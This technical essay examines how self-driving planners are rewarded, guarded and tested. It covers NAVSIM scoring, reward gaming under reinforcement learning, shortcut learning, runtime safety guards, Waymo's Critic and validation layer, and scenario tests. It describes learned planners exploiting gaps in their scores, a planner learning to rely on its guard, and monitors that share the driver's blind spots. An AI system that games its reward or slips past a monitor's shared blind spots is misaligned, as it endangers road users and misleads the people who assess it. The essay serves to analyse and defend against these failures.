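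Researchers defend low collision penalties on the grounds that a high penalty may teach a car that still crashes often to stay parked, so that it never improves. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The experiments they surveyed were run in simulation, one of them in a racing game, so the survey doesn't show what penalties robotaxi companies use.

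### The NAVSIM score as a reward

Some end-to-end planners now train on a benchmark score. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic, is a common choice. A planner receives the sensor data for one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then drives the car along that path while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. *NAVSIM* (2024) defines the score for one scene as

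$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

- $NC$ (no collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object.
- $DAC$ (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road surface.
- $EP$ (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a fraction of what a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed could safely cover.
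- $TTC$ (time to collision) is 0 if at any point the car would hit something within about a second by holding its speed and heading.
- $C$ (comfort) is 0 if acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, exceeds a limit.

A car that makes full progress but comes within a second of a collision scores $(5 + 0 + 2)/12 = 7/12$, the same as a car that stands still and endangers nobody, which scores $(0 + 5 + 2)/12$.

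Training can still reward a planner for trading collision risk for progress, even though a collision multiplies the whole score by zero. *Driving on Registers* (2026) observes that the added terms "allow compromise" while one failure on a multiplied term reduces the score to zero. That is true of a single known outcome, but a planner doesn't know the outcome when it picks a path, and training rewards it for a high average score. Suppose going ends in either a perfect score of 1 or a collision that scores 0, and waiting scores 7/12. Going has the higher average whenever the collision risk is below 5/12, or about 42%. At the same rate, giving up a tenth of the available progress lowers the average score as much as a 4.2% risk of a collision.

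The benchmark uses weights from an earlier competition. The top three entries in its 2024 challenge kept their places when all the weights were set equal. This is decent evidence that the weights are suitable for ranking finished planners, but it doesn't show what a planner would learn from training on them.

### When the car should be standing still

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule about short distances that reduces the penalty for waiting. The scorer divides the car's progress by the larger of its own progress and PDM-Closed's, provided the larger exceeds 5 metres. If neither exceeds 5 metres, any car that has avoided collisions and stayed on the road gets full marks for progress. A car that waits for an oncoming van therefore loses nothing if PDM-Closed would wait too, but drops to 7/12 if PDM-Closed would have gone. In effect, a rule-based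 planner that is given everyone's exact position determines how long to wait for a gap, which the British draft principles leave open.

Under this rule, running a red light at an empty junction can also score the same as waiting, because the first version of the score ignores red lights. If PDM-Closed waits and the car drives through, the rule compares the car's progress with itself and gives it full marks.

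Two further choices reduce the weight of stationary cases. The scorer ignores collisions that happen while the car is standing still, as well as certain collisions from behind, so it may not penalise stopping abruptly in front of a lorry. The designers also removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and heading, including many in which the right choice was to stay put. This makes the test harder, but a planner trained on the remaining scenes gets fewer examples of sensible waiting.

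Human drivers score 94.8% on the standard test scenes. They score 100% for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but only 87.5% for progress. To beat them, a planner therefore has to get further than they did in the same four seconds.

Other benchmarks give a stationary car a lower score. The closed-loop simulator HUGSIM multiplies the average quality of the driving by the fraction of the route completed, according to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), so a parked car scores zero. A car that drives well for half the route and then crashes scores higher than that, so HUGSIM's score would fail the second of Knox and colleagues' checks if used as a reward.

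### What the second version changed

NAVSIM's second version adds two more terms that can reduce the score to zero, driving direction ($DDC$) and traffic lights ($TLC$). It also adds lane keeping ($LK$) and replaces comfort with two terms, one covering the car's recent motion ($HC$) and one comparing successive plans ($EC$). *SimWAM* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \cdot TLC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

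The exchange between progress and near misses survives:

| Outcome of one scene | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Full progress, no faults | 1 | 1 |
| Full progress, time-to-collision failure | 7/12 (0.58) | 11/16 (0.69) |
| Standing still, no other faults | 7/12 (0.58) | 11/16 (0.69) |
| At-fault collision with a road user | 0 | 0 |
| Collision risk at which going equals waiting | 42% | 31% |

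According to *CLOVER* (2026), the full protocol also tests the planner on follow-up scenes, gives most weight to those that begin near where the first plan ended, and multiplies the follow-up score by the first plan's score. A plan that leaves the car in an awkward position can therefore lose points in the follow-up scenes.

The second version also gives a planner full marks on any term where the recorded human driver scores zero. *SafeDrive* (2026) explains that the first version penalised the planner even in those cases. In the documentation of the Autoware Foundation, which maintains open-source driving software, this change applies to every term except the comparison of successive plans. It is reasonable when a driver crosses a line to pass a parked lorry, or when a map error makes a good path look bad. But if the driver ran a red light, a planner that runs it too keeps full marks, which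 is hard to reconcile with a standard based on law-abiding drivers.

Excusing a planner's failure because the human driver also failed can badly distort the score. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a planner that drives straight ahead and receives no information about other road users. With one set of software versions, it scored 79.6 over the standard test scenes, while a replay of the human drivers scored 74.0. A numerical fault in the scorer was sending simulated cars kilometres off the road, including those in the human replay. Because the human replay had left the road, the scorer did not penalise the planner for leaving it too. When the team bypassed the faulty calculation, the human replay scored 88.9 and the planner 13.3.

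The numerical fault was the trigger, and replacing one solver restored a sensible order on a smaller set of scenes with forgiveness still on. But a fresh installation that followed the public instructions reproduced the fault. Anyone who trains on a score could repeat the test with little effort by scoring a planner that cannot see traffic and investigating if it does well.

### What planners learn from the score

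In reinforcement learning on a score like this, the planner proposes paths, the scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring paths more likely. Preference tuning takes pairs of paths and makes the better path in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. People can judge which path is better, but often a formula does.

*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) computes its reward with a formula. To put safety ahead of human style, the formula gives imitation of the human path a weight of only 0.1, against 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 for the other terms. The resulting planner scored 89.6 on NAVSIM's first version, against 88.3 for an earlier planner called WoTE. The gain came from progress (84.2 against 81.9) and road-keeping (97.5 against 96.8). The two terms that concern other road users did not improve. The collision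 score was level or very slightly worse, at 98.4 against 98.5, and the time-to-collision scores were identical.

Zhu and colleagues examined what else changes when planners train for the score. They compared versions trained by imitation with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning:

| Planner | Score | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
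| ReCogDrive, smaller version | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

The first version of the score gives no weight to driving direction, lane keeping or jitter in the planned heading. Three of the planners mostly got worse on these measures as their scores rose, although the change in Qwen-Drive's driving-direction result was too small to count as evidence. NoRD improved on all three measures. It started from a much lower score, so it had more ordinary mistakes to correct, and it can choose only among paths derived from human driving. Training on an incomplete score therefore doesn't always worsen the behaviour the score omits, but the score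 does nothing to prevent this.

The team also checked the omission directly, using 42 pairs of paths. The paths in each pair matched on everything the score measures, but one ran against the traffic direction for an average of 8.8 metres. The mean difference in score was 0.00002.

Qwen-Drive's reward weights progress, time to collision and comfort at 6, 4 and 2, and adds a term for staying near the human path. On the three weighted terms alone, full progress with a near miss scores 8/12 and standing still scores 6/12. The two tie under the benchmark's original weights, so Qwen-Drive's small adjustment favours the near miss. The imitation term may well offset this where the human waited, but that needs checking.

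Gains from reinforcement learning can also depend on how a simulator turns a plan into motion. Zhu and colleagues ran Qwen-Drive on 288 difficult scenes, replanning every half second. When a controller smoothed each plan into motion a car could follow, reinforcement learning raised the score by 0.136. When the simulator moved the car exactly as planned, reinforcement learning lowered the score by 0.388, and the number of times the car left the road rose from 26 to 111. In an earlier set of runs, most of the individual plans had the car slowing down, yet each new plan tended to specify a higher speed than the previous one had. A planner can therefore keep producing plans to brake without the car ever braking, and a score based on single plans would still reward them.

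### What human recordings teach

All the planners in that table first learned from human driving. Imitation has no explicit reward to audit, so the auditor must examine what the recordings contain and which simple rules would fit the recorded driving.

Recordings of human driving contain human habits, including illegal ones. If drivers on a 30 mph road average 34 mph, a network that minimises squared error learns to do about 34. As an invented example, suppose that seven in ten drivers roll through a stop line at 2 metres per second and three stop. The prediction with the least squared error is the average, 1.4 metres per second, so the network never makes a full stop. A planner that learns the whole range of human behaviour would instead stop about three times in ten. Both planners do what their training rewards. Developers can filter out drivers who break the law, but they have to decide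 which rules to enforce and check that enough examples remain of the situations in which most people break them.

Networks can also fit the recordings by learning a shortcut, and the best-known example is copying the previous action. If a driver waits 20 seconds at a junction and then turns, copying is right for 39 of the 40 steps at two frames per second. It fails only when the driver sets off, which is the one step that shows how the driver weighed the gap in traffic. A network that learned this rule would have a low average error but would not have learned when to turn.

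There is good evidence that planners following such rules can look competent. About 75% of scenes in nuScenes, an older dataset, involve simple straight driving, and *NAVSIM* notes that a small network given only the car's own motion matched the best planners there on distance from the human path. Before NAVSIM's scenes were filtered, holding speed and heading scored 79% on them, against 91% for humans. After filtering, it scored 22% and humans scored 95%. A small network given only the car's speed, acceleration and route command, with no view of its surroundings, still scored 65.6 on the filtered test and avoided at-fault collisions in 93% of scenes.

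These results show that a planner could easily pass the tests without seeing the road, but not that a particular planner with cameras ignores them. To check that, an auditor can remove an input and retrain the planner. In NAVSIM's experiments, withholding speed and acceleration from TransFuser, an established camera-and-lidar planner, lowered its score by only 1.5 to 2.6 points, so it was not relying purely on its own motion. A similar test for the left turn would keep the camera images fixed, change the recorded speed, and check whether the planner's decision to go changes.

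Developers have two main ways to repair imitation without a full reward. One is to add examples of trouble. Guan and colleagues credit ChauffeurNet, an early planner, with showing that artificial disturbances in the training data help a network learn to recover from its own mistakes. The other is to add the missing terms to the loss. Sural and Rajkumar (2026), in *DriveSafer*, trained DiffusionDrive with

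$$L = L_{\text{base}} + \lambda_{\text{DAC}} L_{\text{DAC}} + \lambda_{\text{Col}} L_{\text{Col}} + \lambda_{\text{Comf}} L_{\text{Comf}}$$

where the new terms penalise leaving the road, coming within a set distance of other road users, and excessive jerk. The $\lambda$ weights bring back something like the collision weight $w_r$ of a modular planner, and an engineer can read and question them, although only during training.

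With these losses and a further safety check on the finished paths, the number of test scenes scoring zero fell from 653 to 340 out of 12,146. Failures to stay on the road fell from 448 to 154, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The collision score barely changed, from 98.2 to 98.3. Staying on the road is easier than avoiding collisions because the map shows where the road is, while avoiding another vehicle requires predicting what its driver will do.

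### Waymo's Driver and its Critic

Waymo combines most of these signals. It adapts a single foundation model into three large "teacher" models, one each for its Driver, Simulator and Critic. The teachers are too large for everyday use, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to imitate them.

Training then runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the Driver practises in the Simulator and receives rewards and penalties, with the Critic supplying feedback. In the outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's road records, Waymo generates better alternatives for the Driver to learn from, and the Critic checks in simulation that the problem has gone. A release still has to pass Waymo's safety review. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but it now has far more data from driverless miles. This should reduce the influence of human speeding and rolling stops, but increase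 the influence of any existing Driver habits that the Critic fails to flag.

This arrangement makes the Critic's independence important. If the foundation model has never learned that a certain hand signal means "stop", the Driver may ignore the signal and the Critic may not flag the mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that the Driver makes a bad choice at one junction in 1,000 and the Critic misses 5% of bad choices. If their errors are unrelated, the Critic misses a bad choice at one junction in 20,000. If half the bad choices come from a gap in knowledge that both models share, and the Critic misses all of those and 5% of the rest, the figure is about one in 1,900.

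Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* acknowledges that without a strong Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". The company tunes the Critic to catch unsafe and illegal driving as well as hesitant turns and uncomfortable braking, and combines the Critic's judgements with "calibrated driving data". It also relies on several other evaluation methods, expert human judgement and formal safety governance, and a separate validation layer on the vehicle checks paths.

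These safeguards are sensible, and some of the Critic's work needs little judgement. In a simulation the positions of all the objects are known, so collisions can be detected from geometry. But the answer presents the Critic as the solution to self-grading without explaining how Waymo keeps a Critic built on the Driver's own foundation model from missing the same problems as the Driver. Waymo could provide better evidence by reporting how often the Critic misses bad driving first identified by others, such as passengers, other road users or human reviewers who had not seen the Critic's assessment. Neither account includes this rate or the weights that Waymo's rewards place on progress and collisions.

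## Limiting the planner with checks while it drives

A planner that learned from a flawed training signal can still drive acceptably if another component stops its worst choices. A runtime guard checks each path the planner proposes and, if necessary, replaces it before the car acts on it. According to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a PwC consultant said at a summit in September that most developers now combine an end-to-end network with rule-based safety limits. Guan and colleagues still list runtime safety assurance among the open problems of end-to-end driving.

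### From proposed path to replacement

An older system gives the clearest published account of how a guard works. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, added one to a planner that had learned from 300 hours of human driving in San Francisco and Palo Alto. The planner received a list of detected objects and a map, so it was a learned planner inside a modular system. At a left turn across traffic, the process would run like this:

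1. The planner proposes a path that starts the turn now.
2. The guard checks that the car can physically follow the path, using limits on acceleration, jerk and curvature from vehicle tests.
3. It checks whether the path would run a red light or stop sign, violate another driver's right of way, or leave the road surface.
4. It compares the path with the predicted positions of other road users, looking for overlaps, short distances and short times to collision.
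5. If the path passes, the car follows it unchanged. If it fails any check, the guard generates alternatives along the lane, such as holding a speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop, and checks those too.
6. The car follows the passing alternative $\tau^i$ that is closest to the planner's path $\bar\tau$:

$$\tau = \arg\min_{\tau^i} \lVert \bar\tau - \tau^i \rVert_2$$

The team tested the planner with and without the guard in closed-loop simulation, using 80 hours of recorded driving held out from training.

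| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the recorded driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The guard removed 95% of the collisions, but the car fell behind the human driver about 30% more often. The remaining 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles are about one every 350 km. That is poor by human standards, although the test counted coming within 5 cm of an object or the road boundary as a collision.

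Vitelli and colleagues also drove the system for just over 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The car followed the guard's fallback paths for about 7.9% of the driving time. At the collision rate found in simulation, a 150-mile drive has about an even chance of having no collision. The road test therefore showed that the system could work in real traffic but gave little evidence of how safe it was.

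### Limiting the pedals and steering

A guard can also act later, on the commands that go to the car's controls. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) attached such a guard to TFv6, an unmodified end-to-end planner, in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*. "Neuro-symbolic" means that explicit rules constrain what a neural network proposes. The guard's five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance in the style of RSS, the minimum-gap formula described earlier.

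Each rule produces a limit on one command. For a red light at distance $d$, the guard first calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop, then converts the difference from its current speed $v$ into a limit $g$ on a scale from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle):

$$v_{\text{stop}} = \sqrt{2\,a_{\text{brake}}\,d} \qquad g = \frac{v_{\text{stop}} - v}{v_{\text{comfort}}}$$

Suppose the stop line is 20 metres away, $a_{\text{brake}}$ is 4 m/s² and the scaling constant $v_{\text{comfort}}$ is 5 m/s (both values are invented). Then $v_{\text{stop}}$ is 12.6 m/s. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s, the limit is about −0.47, so the guard changes a light throttle command to braking at roughly half strength. If the planner was already braking harder than that, the guard leaves its command unchanged.

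The test used Fail2Drive, a set of short simulated routes with rare hazards. Each hazard appears once with familiar objects and layouts and once with unfamiliar ones.

| Measure | TFv6 alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly, familiar version | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Routes completed cleanly, unfamiliar version | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score, familiar version | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Driving score, unfamiliar version | 79.5 | 80.0 |
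| Runs with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Runs with a collision with fixed surroundings | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Runs with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Runs that broke the minimum-speed rule | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard helped most in situations the planner could not handle well. The collision percentages are consistent with 300 runs, so vehicle collisions fell from 14 to 10, which could easily be chance. The fall from 45 to 23 collisions with fixed objects is much better evidence that the guard helped. The team took TFv6's scores from a public leaderboard and ran only the guarded version itself, so small differences between the two deserve little weight.

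On Bench2Drive, a test with scenarios familiar to the planner, the guard lowered the driving score from 94.5 to 89 and clean completions from 99.0% to 94.8%. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that when a guard lowers a driving score, the metric is at fault, because it can rank a car that crashes late above one that waits. They have a point about crashes, but the trade-off also includes lost time.

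### Picking the safest of several paths

DriveSafer, the 2026 system from Sural and Rajkumar, combines two methods. The penalties described in the previous section apply only during training, where they change what the network learns. While the car is driving, a separate procedure works on the network's finished paths.

That procedure makes variants of the network's top-ranked path, with 5% changes in heading and speed and sideways shifts of less than a metre. It adds the network's second- and third-ranked paths, scores all of them against a map and the predicted movements of other road users, and selects the safest. A car at motorway speed may cover 100 metres during a four-second plan, so a small change in heading can be enough to keep it on the road.

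On NAVSIM, the full system scored 90.3 against 88.1 for DiffusionDrive, its base planner. Its progress score rose from 82.2 to 84.4, whereas both of the guards above reduced progress. Sural and Rajkumar don't report separate results for the training penalties and the path selection, so it is unclear how much either would help alone. The selection also sets no hard limit, so if every candidate is bad, the car gets the least bad one. The full system still scored zero in some scenes, though in about half as many as DiffusionDrive.

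### Waymo's validation layer

Each Waymo vehicle has a layer, which the company calls a "hard backstop", that checks every path its Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic law. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, says that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. He gave no figures comparing the two designs. Waymo has more driverless experience than anyone, but, as Axios points out, a high standard also protects its lead over newer rivals.

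The company describes the layer as both "independent" and "AI-based", and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. These descriptions can be compatible. A learned component might estimate whether the oncoming van has right of way, and a fixed rule might then block any path that fails to yield. The rule is hard, but its input is a learned estimate. If the network itself determines which paths are acceptable, the boundary is learned too, and it is hard only in the sense that the Driver can't override it. Reinforcement learning also needs a reward, so someone should audit the validation layer's own training signal.

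A checker could be independent of the planner in its code, computer, training or sensing. A separate computer helps if the main one fails, but not if the planner and checker both miss the same vehicle. Waymo's 2025 account suggests that the two share at least some inputs. One part of its foundation model generates both the vehicle's paths and "signals for trajectory validation", and the same model supplies the readable objects and road layout that make the checks possible. The smaller models on the vehicle have the same structure.

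The validation layer may also receive lidar or radar data by a separate route, which would make its independence much more convincing, but neither of Waymo's accounts describes such a route. A good test would be to delete the van from the Driver's list of objects in simulation and measure how often the layer still blocks the turn.

### NVIDIA's two stacks

NVIDIA runs a modular stack and an end-to-end model side by side, and its product brief shows both receiving sensor data (NVIDIA, 2025). The modular stack produces a fallback plan, while safety guardrails check the end-to-end model's plan. The car's controls then receive either the validated plan or the fallback.

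NVIDIA supplies a two-stack system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end stack does the main driving, and a classical stack adds redundancy and guardrails. The system is Level 2, so a human driver supervises it. Its record on the road will therefore be weak evidence of how the design would perform in a robotaxi.

NVIDIA has given different explanations of how the system chooses between the two plans. According to the product brief, the choice depends on the guardrails. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in a speech at the CES trade show that an evaluator returns control to the simpler stack when the system is "not very confident", as TechInformed (2026) reported. At the September summit, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun described an arbitration layer that rates the paths from both stacks in real time and selects one, according to Nikkei Business.

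These may all be parts of one mechanism, but they have different weaknesses. A switch that relies on confidence fails when the network is confidently wrong. An arbiter that rates paths has to compare delay and risk on one scale. Suppose the classical stack would wait 4 seconds for the van and the learned one would go at a collision risk of 0.001. To choose, the arbiter needs a weight for delay relative to risk, much like $w_r$ in a modular planner's cost function. Engineers can inspect that weight more easily than a preference spread across a network, which could be an advantage. But an assessor needs to see the weight, and none of NVIDIA's descriptions gives it.

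In the research system *Mosaic* (2026), a learned planner and the rule-based PDM-Closed each propose a path, and both paths go through the same verification. A cost function chooses between the paths that pass, and the car makes an emergency stop if neither does. The rule-based fallback is not necessarily the weaker driver. In one simulation with reacting traffic, PDM-Closed scored 92.1 and the learned planner FlowDrive scored 85.4. That comparison favors PDM-Closed because it picks its path with a formula very similar to the benchmark's own score, according to *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026).

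NVIDIA has a clearer basis than Waymo for claiming independence, because it says its classical stack has its own safety-certified perception as well as planning. It also describes the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions. The two stacks could still miss the same van if it is hidden from every sensor, or if engineers trained both perception systems on similar data.

### Preferences inside the limits

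Suppose a guard blocks any left turn that would leave less than 3 seconds before the oncoming car arrives. One planner turns whenever it has 3.1 seconds, and another waits for 8. The guard never blocks either. If the shorter gap has a collision risk of 1 in 100,000 and the longer one 1 in 10 million, a fleet with the first planner will have a hundred times as many crashes at these turns.

At best, a guard proves that every path the car follows lies within a permitted set, provided the guard perceives the road correctly. This limits the planner's behaviour, but assuring its objective also requires evidence about how it chooses among the permitted paths, which the guard doesn't provide. Nor can the guard correct an overly cautious planner. The neuro-symbolic guard can only slow the car or reduce its steering, and SafetyNet accepts any path that passes its checks, including one that waits at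 an empty junction.

The planner's preferences can still influence the replacement path. SafetyNet uses the passing alternative closest to the original proposal, so an aggressive planner may get a path that barely passes. DriveSafer overrides more of the planner's preferences because it looks for the safest candidate, but the planner still supplies the candidates.

If engineers tightened the limits until only the intended behaviour remained, they would have written most of a rule-based planner and left the network little to decide. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* replaces the learned planner entirely with textbook planners. Most developers want the network's flexibility, so they set looser limits and have to use other means to assess how it chooses among the options those limits allow.

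Loose limits are still worth having, because forbidding collisions doesn't require a full account of good driving. But people may treat a guarded car's clean record as evidence about the planner. Vitelli and colleagues found that their guard kept collisions close to zero even with planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving, and they recommend it as a way to deploy immature planners safely. The same result suggests that the guarded collision rate is little help in assessing the planner's objective, since it hardly distinguishes a good planner from a bad one.

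The record of interventions is more informative. When the team sorted the interventions by hand, it found that the planner cut corners, underestimated the size of large vehicles and sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic near traffic lights. The team concluded that the failure to yield came from the artificial disturbances it had added during training.

### When both miss the same van

If a fifth of a planner's dangerous proposals result from vehicles that neither the planner nor the guard has detected, the guard can stop at most 80% of the dangerous proposals, however strict its rules. SafetyNet's guard shared the planner's perception system. DriveSafer's path selection relies on its own network's forecasts of where other road users will go, and the neuro-symbolic guard gets its objects, road layout and planned waypoints from the planner it is checking.

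The SafetyNet simulation could not measure the effect of missed detections well. Its recordings contained only what the car's perception system had detected, so a cyclist the system had missed was absent from the simulation and the simulated car could not hit them. The 95% reduction therefore mostly concerns planning errors around road users the system had detected.

Fail2Drive simulates the sensors as well, so perception errors can cause crashes there. In one scene, TFv6 accelerated towards a painted wall it had mistaken for open road. The guard stopped the car because one of its checks brakes for any solid object that radar detects on the planned path, however the network classifies it. This is a good reason to give a guard at least one direct source of sensor data. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues accept that their safety guarantee still depends on correct perception of the hazard.

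### Needless braking and conflicting rules

A guard that brakes at every doubtful radar reflection will rarely miss a van, but it will often brake unnecessarily. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* (Topan, Anand and colleagues) gives an illustrative target for automatic emergency braking of one false activation at high speed per 10,000 hours. If the system checks the road ten times a second, that allows one false alarm in 360 million checks. Real systems can wait for several alarms in a row before braking, which makes the target easier to meet but delays braking when the obstacle is real.

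Topan and colleagues note that replaying recorded sensor data is enough to test for false braking, because the false trigger is itself the failure. Checking whether a guard prevents crashes usually requires a closed-loop simulation, which takes far more resources. Developers who report the collisions a guard prevented therefore have little excuse for not reporting false braking too.

When rules conflict, the neuro-symbolic guard applies the strictest limit, so slowing down always takes priority. This has the same weakness as other strict rankings. None of the five rules considers traffic behind the car, so the guard would not account for an ambulance waiting behind it at a red light.

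Limits on separate commands can also interact badly. Suppose the planner outputs a path that steers around a stopped car without stopping. If the guard blocks the throttle but allows the steering, the car may stop across the lane line, in a position that nobody planned. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues reduce this risk by loosening the obstacle rule when the planned path clearly goes around the obstacle. SafetyNet avoids it by replacing whole paths, which it can check from start to finish.

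Sometimes the guard has no good option left. In one SafetyNet simulation, the guard allowed the planner to drive close to the centre line, and then an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The fallback path could not keep a comfortable distance from it. In a Fail2Drive scene, TFv6 steered into the oncoming lane, no permitted command was left, and the guard stopped the car. *Mosaic*'s emergency stop doesn't have to pass verification. Stopping is a sensible last resort on a quiet street, but it may cause a crash in an oncoming lane or on a motorway. A guard can avoid some of these situations by allowing a path only if a safe escape from it will remain available.

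### A planner that leans on its guard

If developers leave the guard on during reinforcement learning, the planner may learn to rely on it. The junction reward from Isele and colleagues favoured going a second earlier if that added less than about 0.45 percentage points of collision risk. If a guard prevented 19 of every 20 collisions, and the planner lost no reward when the guard stepped in, the planner would be penalised for only a twentieth of the collisions its plans would otherwise cause. The reward would then favour going a second earlier even if that added up to about 9 percentage points of collision risk without the guard.

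This is still an argument about incentives, because none of the published tests above measured the problem. SafetyNet's planner learned by imitation, and its guard was used only after training. TFv6 was also trained before its guard was added. The problem would matter most for a company that trains its planner by reinforcement learning in a simulator that includes its full driving software.

The reward should penalise dangerous proposals using the simulator's true positions, whether or not the guard catches them. If it only deducts points when the guard intervenes, a planner can avoid the deduction by taking risks that the guard fails to detect. Developers can then switch the guard off in simulation and compare the planner's proposals before and after training. If collisions without the guard have increased while those with the guard have stayed level, the planner has learned to rely on the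 guard.

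## Testing the trade-off in scenarios and simulation

Developers can safely run a planner with its guard switched off only in simulation, and much of the other evidence about a planner must also come from simulation. In a scenario test, the planner drives through a short, defined traffic situation and the tester scores the outcome. The tester can send a van through the same junction a thousand times, slightly faster or closer each time, without endangering anyone.

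Waymo's *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes such tests in unusual detail. The company ran them on its software before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. They cover conflicts that somebody else starts, such as a driver running a red light, and that call for urgent braking or steering.

### From crash records to 13,000 scenarios

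Waymo's engineers list combinations of road users, positions, manoeuvres, signals and road features, then discard those that cannot lead to a conflict or lie outside the ODD. They check the list against American crash databases and recordings of everyday driving, which show the seconds before a crash in far more detail than police reports do.

Waymo adds test scenarios for each new city. Its cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians in San Francisco and central Phoenix as in suburban Chandler, Arizona. The team therefore added scenarios in which pedestrians break away from a crowd, and one in which a pedestrian jumps out of the back of a double-parked lorry.

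Engineers turn each description into many concrete tests by varying speeds, braking, times to collision and obstructions to the view. Nobody can run every combination, so the team picks representative ones and concentrates on conflicts that a good driver might or might not avoid. To check that a group of scenarios can be used to distinguish better driving from worse, the team changes the response time of its reference driver in steps and looks for a statistically significant change in the failure rate. If it finds none, it collects more scenarios. The team does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur on the road, so the share of failed tests is not a crash rate.

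Most of the scenarios start as sensor recordings from a test track, where drivers act out the conflict at a safe distance. The simulation can then move the other vehicle closer or speed it up. Waymo's driving software, including perception, runs in closed loop on the resulting scenario. The set for San Francisco and Phoenix had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving pedestrians or cyclists.

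Waymo checked the coverage of this set against 419 events from test drives in which a safety driver had taken over and simulation showed that somebody else's action would otherwise have led to a collision. The set had no counterpart for 106 of them (25%), including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. The team added the missing scenarios. Kusano and colleagues conclude that the set already covered most conflicts, which is fair, but a quarter is a lot to miss after years of test driving. Repeating the check on the next 400 events, and the 400 after that, would give more convincing evidence, because a falling share of missing events would show that coverage was improving.

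Other testers use adaptive search, which uses the planner's failures to choose the next test. This method is good at finding unexpected failures, but it runs different tests on each release, which makes releases hard to compare. Waymo therefore uses a fixed set here and looks for unknown failures by other means.

### An attentive driver as the pass mark

Some of these conflicts would defeat anyone, so Waymo compares its software with a simulated human called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". NIEON's response time depends on how quickly the danger develops:

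$$t_{\text{response}} = a + b \times t_{\text{ramp-up}}$$

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold, so NIEON responds sooner to a car that swerves suddenly than to one that drifts across. Waymo fits the line to recordings of human drivers who were watching the road. Lowering $a$ makes the test stricter, and Waymo uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

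No real driver performs as well as NIEON all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. NIEON is also scored on the best of three responses (braking, swerving left and swerving right), while a person has to pick one.

Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user. Its software must do at least as well as NIEON in every group, on both collisions and likely serious injuries, so good results with cars cannot offset poor results with cyclists. A collision counts as a likely serious injury if the estimated probability of one is at least 5% for a crash between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The San Francisco and Phoenix software passed, but Kusano and colleagues do not give the margins.

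In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report results for 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in and around Chandler. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and removed 93% of the serious-injury risk, while NIEON prevented 10 and removed 84%. A difference of two collisions is weak evidence that the software is better. The 84% figure is more useful because it shows that NIEON is a demanding standard.

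### The speed before the danger appears

NIEON takes over only once a conflict has begun, starting from the speed and position set by Waymo's software. If the software approaches a line of parked cars too fast, NIEON starts at that speed too. The comparison therefore measures emergency responses but not the earlier caution that might have made them unnecessary.

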